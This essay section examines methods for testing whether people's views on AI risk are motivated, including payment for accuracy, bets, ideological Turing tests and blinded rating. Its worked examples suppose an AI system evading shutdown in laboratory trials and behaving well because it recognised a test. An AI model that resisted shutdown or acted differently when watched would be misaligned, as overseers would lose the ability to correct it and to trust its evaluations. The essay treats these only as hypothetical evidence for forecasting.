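The self-affirmation experiments also changed a motive by easing a threat to people's self-respect. But nobody can randomly assign Piet, who sells AI tutoring software, to a different job, so tests of a single person have to be cruder.

### Paying people to be right

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about the economy. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested whether partisans believe their answers. In the first experiment, some participants got a better chance of winning a gift card in a raffle if they answered correctly, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half among them. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took this as evidence that people don't really believe what they say in such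 surveys.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked partisans about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were wrong in favor of the respondent's party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a difference of 11.5 points. When the researchers paid one or two dollars for each correct answer, the difference fell to 6.1 points. That reduction is larger than usual. Across 44 American studies that used payment or other methods to get more candid answers, the average gap between the parties shrank by about a quarter.

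Money may not be necessary. In one of their two surveys, Prior and colleagues told some respondents only that accurate answers were important to the research. The difference was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 among those who were paid, and 9.9 among those who received neither the message nor payment. So some people may have been giving the first answer that suited their party and could do better when they tried. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* quotes the researcher Graham, who thinks it is still unclear whether payment stops people from lying or makes them reason more fairly.

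Paying people for accuracy mainly reveals answers that they don't hold on reflection. A skeptic who sincerely believes what he wishes were true will give the same answer whether or not he is paid. Thaler's participants earned more for judging the messages accurately but still trusted the welcome ones too much.

Payment also fails completely for extinction. Suppose a researcher asks Nadia, who is worried about AI, for the probability of some event and pays her by a standard rule. If she answers r, she gets 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, she can expect

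p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²)

This is largest when r equals p, so honesty pays. If she believes 20%, she can expect 84 cents for saying 20% and 80 cents for saying zero. But if the event is human extinction, she will never collect the first part, and all she can expect is

(1 − p) × (1 − r²)

Her average payment is largest when r is zero, whatever she believes. She would now earn 77 cents on average by saying 20%, and would still earn 80 cents by saying zero.

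Researchers have methods for getting honest answers to questions they can't check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses one called the intimidation method, in which researchers tell people that honest answers score best but don't explain the scoring. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people received a little money for every name they said they recognised, although some of the names were decoys. The payment encouraged false claims, and the method almost eliminated them. It worked less well on a question about charity, where 81% voted to give when the donation was hypothetical, 66% when it was hypothetical and researchers used the method, and 40% when it was real. Even a perfect version would only make Piet say what he believes, and he may already be doing that.

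### Committing in advance

A researcher can instead ask a person whether an event will happen by a set date, such as 2030. The person writes down how likely she thinks the event is, and how likely she would think catastrophe is if the event happened and if it didn't. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did this with their cruxes.

Scientists do something similar when they register their predictions before collecting data. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) predicted that people who had read more about a topic, or argued about it more often, would be better at stating the opposing view. The data didn't support this, and on one measure the people who had read and argued most about veganism did worse. Because the prediction was on record, the researchers couldn't claim afterward that they had expected this result.

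A bet makes being wrong cost money. Suppose an independent laboratory is about to run 1,000 trials to see whether a new AI system evades being switched off. Ruth, the control engineer, thinks there is a 20% chance that it will do so more than ten times, and Nadia thinks there is a 60% chance. Nadia could pay Ruth $40 for a promise of $100 if the system evades shutdown more than ten times. By her own estimate, each would expect to gain $20, so if either refuses, she may not believe that estimate, or she may dislike gambling or distrust the laboratory.

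People have tried to design bets on the end of the world by paying the worried person first. Ruth could give Nadia $100 now, and Nadia could promise to repay $200 in 14 years if humanity is still around. Nadia might accept simply because she needs a loan, even if she thinks the chance of extinction is below 50%, since $100 invested at 5% a year grows to $198 in that time.

The easiest way to game a commitment is to choose an event that almost certainly won't happen, or one whose wording leaves room for argument. People can also pick events with little bearing on the main question. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and is worried about AI, discussed his own failed forecast about unemployment on another podcast. Admitting the failure is to his credit, but AI could leave most people in work and still be dangerous, so the failure needn't change his estimate of the risk much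 unless he had said beforehand that it would.

### Passing for the other side

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a different test on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person, and offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

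One test is whether a skeptic can pass for someone who believes the AI risk arguments, which should be hard for a skeptic who has avoided them. But this test may be too easy. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, with half of them pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance. Strong partisans pretended as convincingly as moderates did. If AI risk is similar, someone with a strong motive for rejecting the arguments could pass as easily as someone without one.

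Brand and colleagues asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about veganism, Brexit or Covid vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent of the position passed if supporters agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with each other's reasons. About 54% passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who passed were a little less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral. Brand and colleagues note that a test of mimicry can't show what the mimic believes.

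Failing the test can also mislead. The law professor Ilya Somin, a libertarian, tried to pass for a liberal on his blog, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he points out that readers knew his real views. He also thinks he left out the aggressive remarks about free-market supporters that many real liberals make. A skeptic could similarly fail by making the case for AI risk more politely than its supporters do.

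No one seems to have run a proper trial on AI risk, with judges who don't know who is pretending. The closest attempts have been informal. Before debating the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, Shapira rehearsed Hanson's side at length, but he admits in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that he still couldn't predict all of Hanson's answers. An episode of Doom Debates also has a segment called "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", but the opponent whose view he stated knew who he was. In the 2023 project, skeptics and concerned participants listed each other's best arguments fairly well, again without blind judges.

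Anyone running a proper trial now would have to stop people from cheating with chatbots, which can write a convincing paragraph for either side in seconds. The live questions Caplan proposed would make cheating harder. They would also show whether a person understands how the arguments fit together or has only memorised a few.

### Reversing the result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether imagining the opposite result makes people less biased. Participants judged evidence on a social issue in one experiment and tested a hunch about someone's personality in another. The researchers told some of those judging evidence to be as fair as they could, and others to ask at each step whether they would have made the same judgment if the same study had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did, probably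 because people who are trying to be fair already think they are succeeding.

The method has also helped with numerical estimates. People who have just seen a figure tend to give estimates close to it, even when they have no reason to trust it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler et al., 2000) found that the figure affected people less if they first thought of reasons it might be wrong, and one of its studies used experts. Someone who has repeated "one in five" or "under 1%" for years could try the same exercise, though people who argue against their own view sometimes end up more confident in it.

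This test is also easy to cheat. If a friend asks Piet whether he would have been as hard on a reassuring essay, he can say yes, and he may believe it. A better test is to hide the conclusion. His friend could tell him that an essay takes ten data points from five years of tests and extends the trend by six years, then ask whether that is reasonable. She would tell him whether the essay predicts disaster or safety only after he answers. If he then changes his answer, he needs a reason based on the subject of the data, such as an expected shortage of chips.

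### Raters who don't know the author

Outsiders can also judge how well someone reasons without knowing which side that person is on. Brand and colleagues rewrote phrases such as "they might be scared of needles" in the first person and removed sarcastic remarks, because either could have revealed the writer's side.

But raters can still see an argument's conclusion when its author is hidden. On a seven-point agreement scale, vegans gave arguments for veganism an average of 6 and arguments against it 2.3, without knowing who had written them. Agreeing with an argument is different from judging its quality, so raters of arguments about AI would need a narrower question, such as whether a reply answers the objection it responds to. The raters should include both skeptics and people who are worried about AI risk, so that neither side sets the standard alone.

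Asking people to answer the best objection to their view detects poor reasoning more reliably than it detects motives. Suppose Piet and Ruth each write a one-page answer, and raters find that Ruth deals with the objection while Piet changes the subject. Piet may be avoiding the objection, or he may just be bad at arguing. He could also get a high mark by copying Ruth's reasoning, even if he accepts it only because it suits him.

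### Who can run each test

Anyone can run Alexander's three tests of whether money explains the AI companies' warnings using only public facts. Most of the tests here need the cooperation of the person being tested, and someone who is avoiding the subject may refuse.

| Test | On a public figure who won't cooperate | On someone who agrees to take part | Alone, on oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | No | Yes, for facts and short-range forecasts | No |
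| Advance commitment or bet | Only if he has published a clear prediction | Yes | A written commitment, yes |
| Ideological Turing test | Roughly, from how he describes the other side | Yes | No, because it needs judges from the other side |
| Reversed result | Only by comparing what he said about different arguments | Yes, if he judges the method before he learns the conclusion | Yes, but nobody else can check the answer |
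| Blinded rating | Yes, on his published writing | Yes | No |

Only the question that Lord, Lepper and Preston used depends entirely on a person's honesty with herself. Combining the question with a written commitment makes it harder for her to fool herself.

### A self-check for Ruth and Nadia

Before the laboratory runs its 1,000 trials, Ruth and Nadia each write down four numbers. (All of them are invented.)

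| | Ruth, a skeptic | Nadia, who is worried |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe now | 3% | 27% |
| Chance that the system evades shutdown more than ten times | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 9% | 31% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 1.5% | 21% |

Each then checks that her two possible future estimates average out to her present one. For Ruth, 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3%. For Nadia, 0.6 × 31% + 0.4 × 21% = 27%.

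Suppose the system evades shutdown 40 times. Ruth's first thought is that the trials were artificial and prove nothing. She asks herself whether she would have said so if the system had obeyed every time, and sees from her sheet that she had planned to lower her estimate to 1.5% in that case. If she now stays at 3%, the average of her two estimates, weighted by how likely she thought each result was, is only 1.8%, which should have been her estimate before the trials began. So she should either go up to 9% or decide that artificial trials are weak evidence either way. In the second case, she also has to stop citing obedient systems in earlier trials of the same kind as a reason for her low estimate.

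Suppose instead that the system obeys all 1,000 times. Nadia should lower her estimate from 27% to 21%, unless she learns something new, such as that the system's logs contain a reference to a test. Her first thought is that the system recognised the test and behaved well on purpose. This is a better objection than Ruth's, because it gives her a reason to distrust obedience that doesn't apply equally to evasion. But her 21% should already allow for this possibility, because she knew about it when she wrote the figure down. If she stays at 27%, her two estimates average 29.4%, which is higher than the number she started with. If the logs contain no reference to a test, she shouldn't treat that as proof that the system was hiding what it knew.
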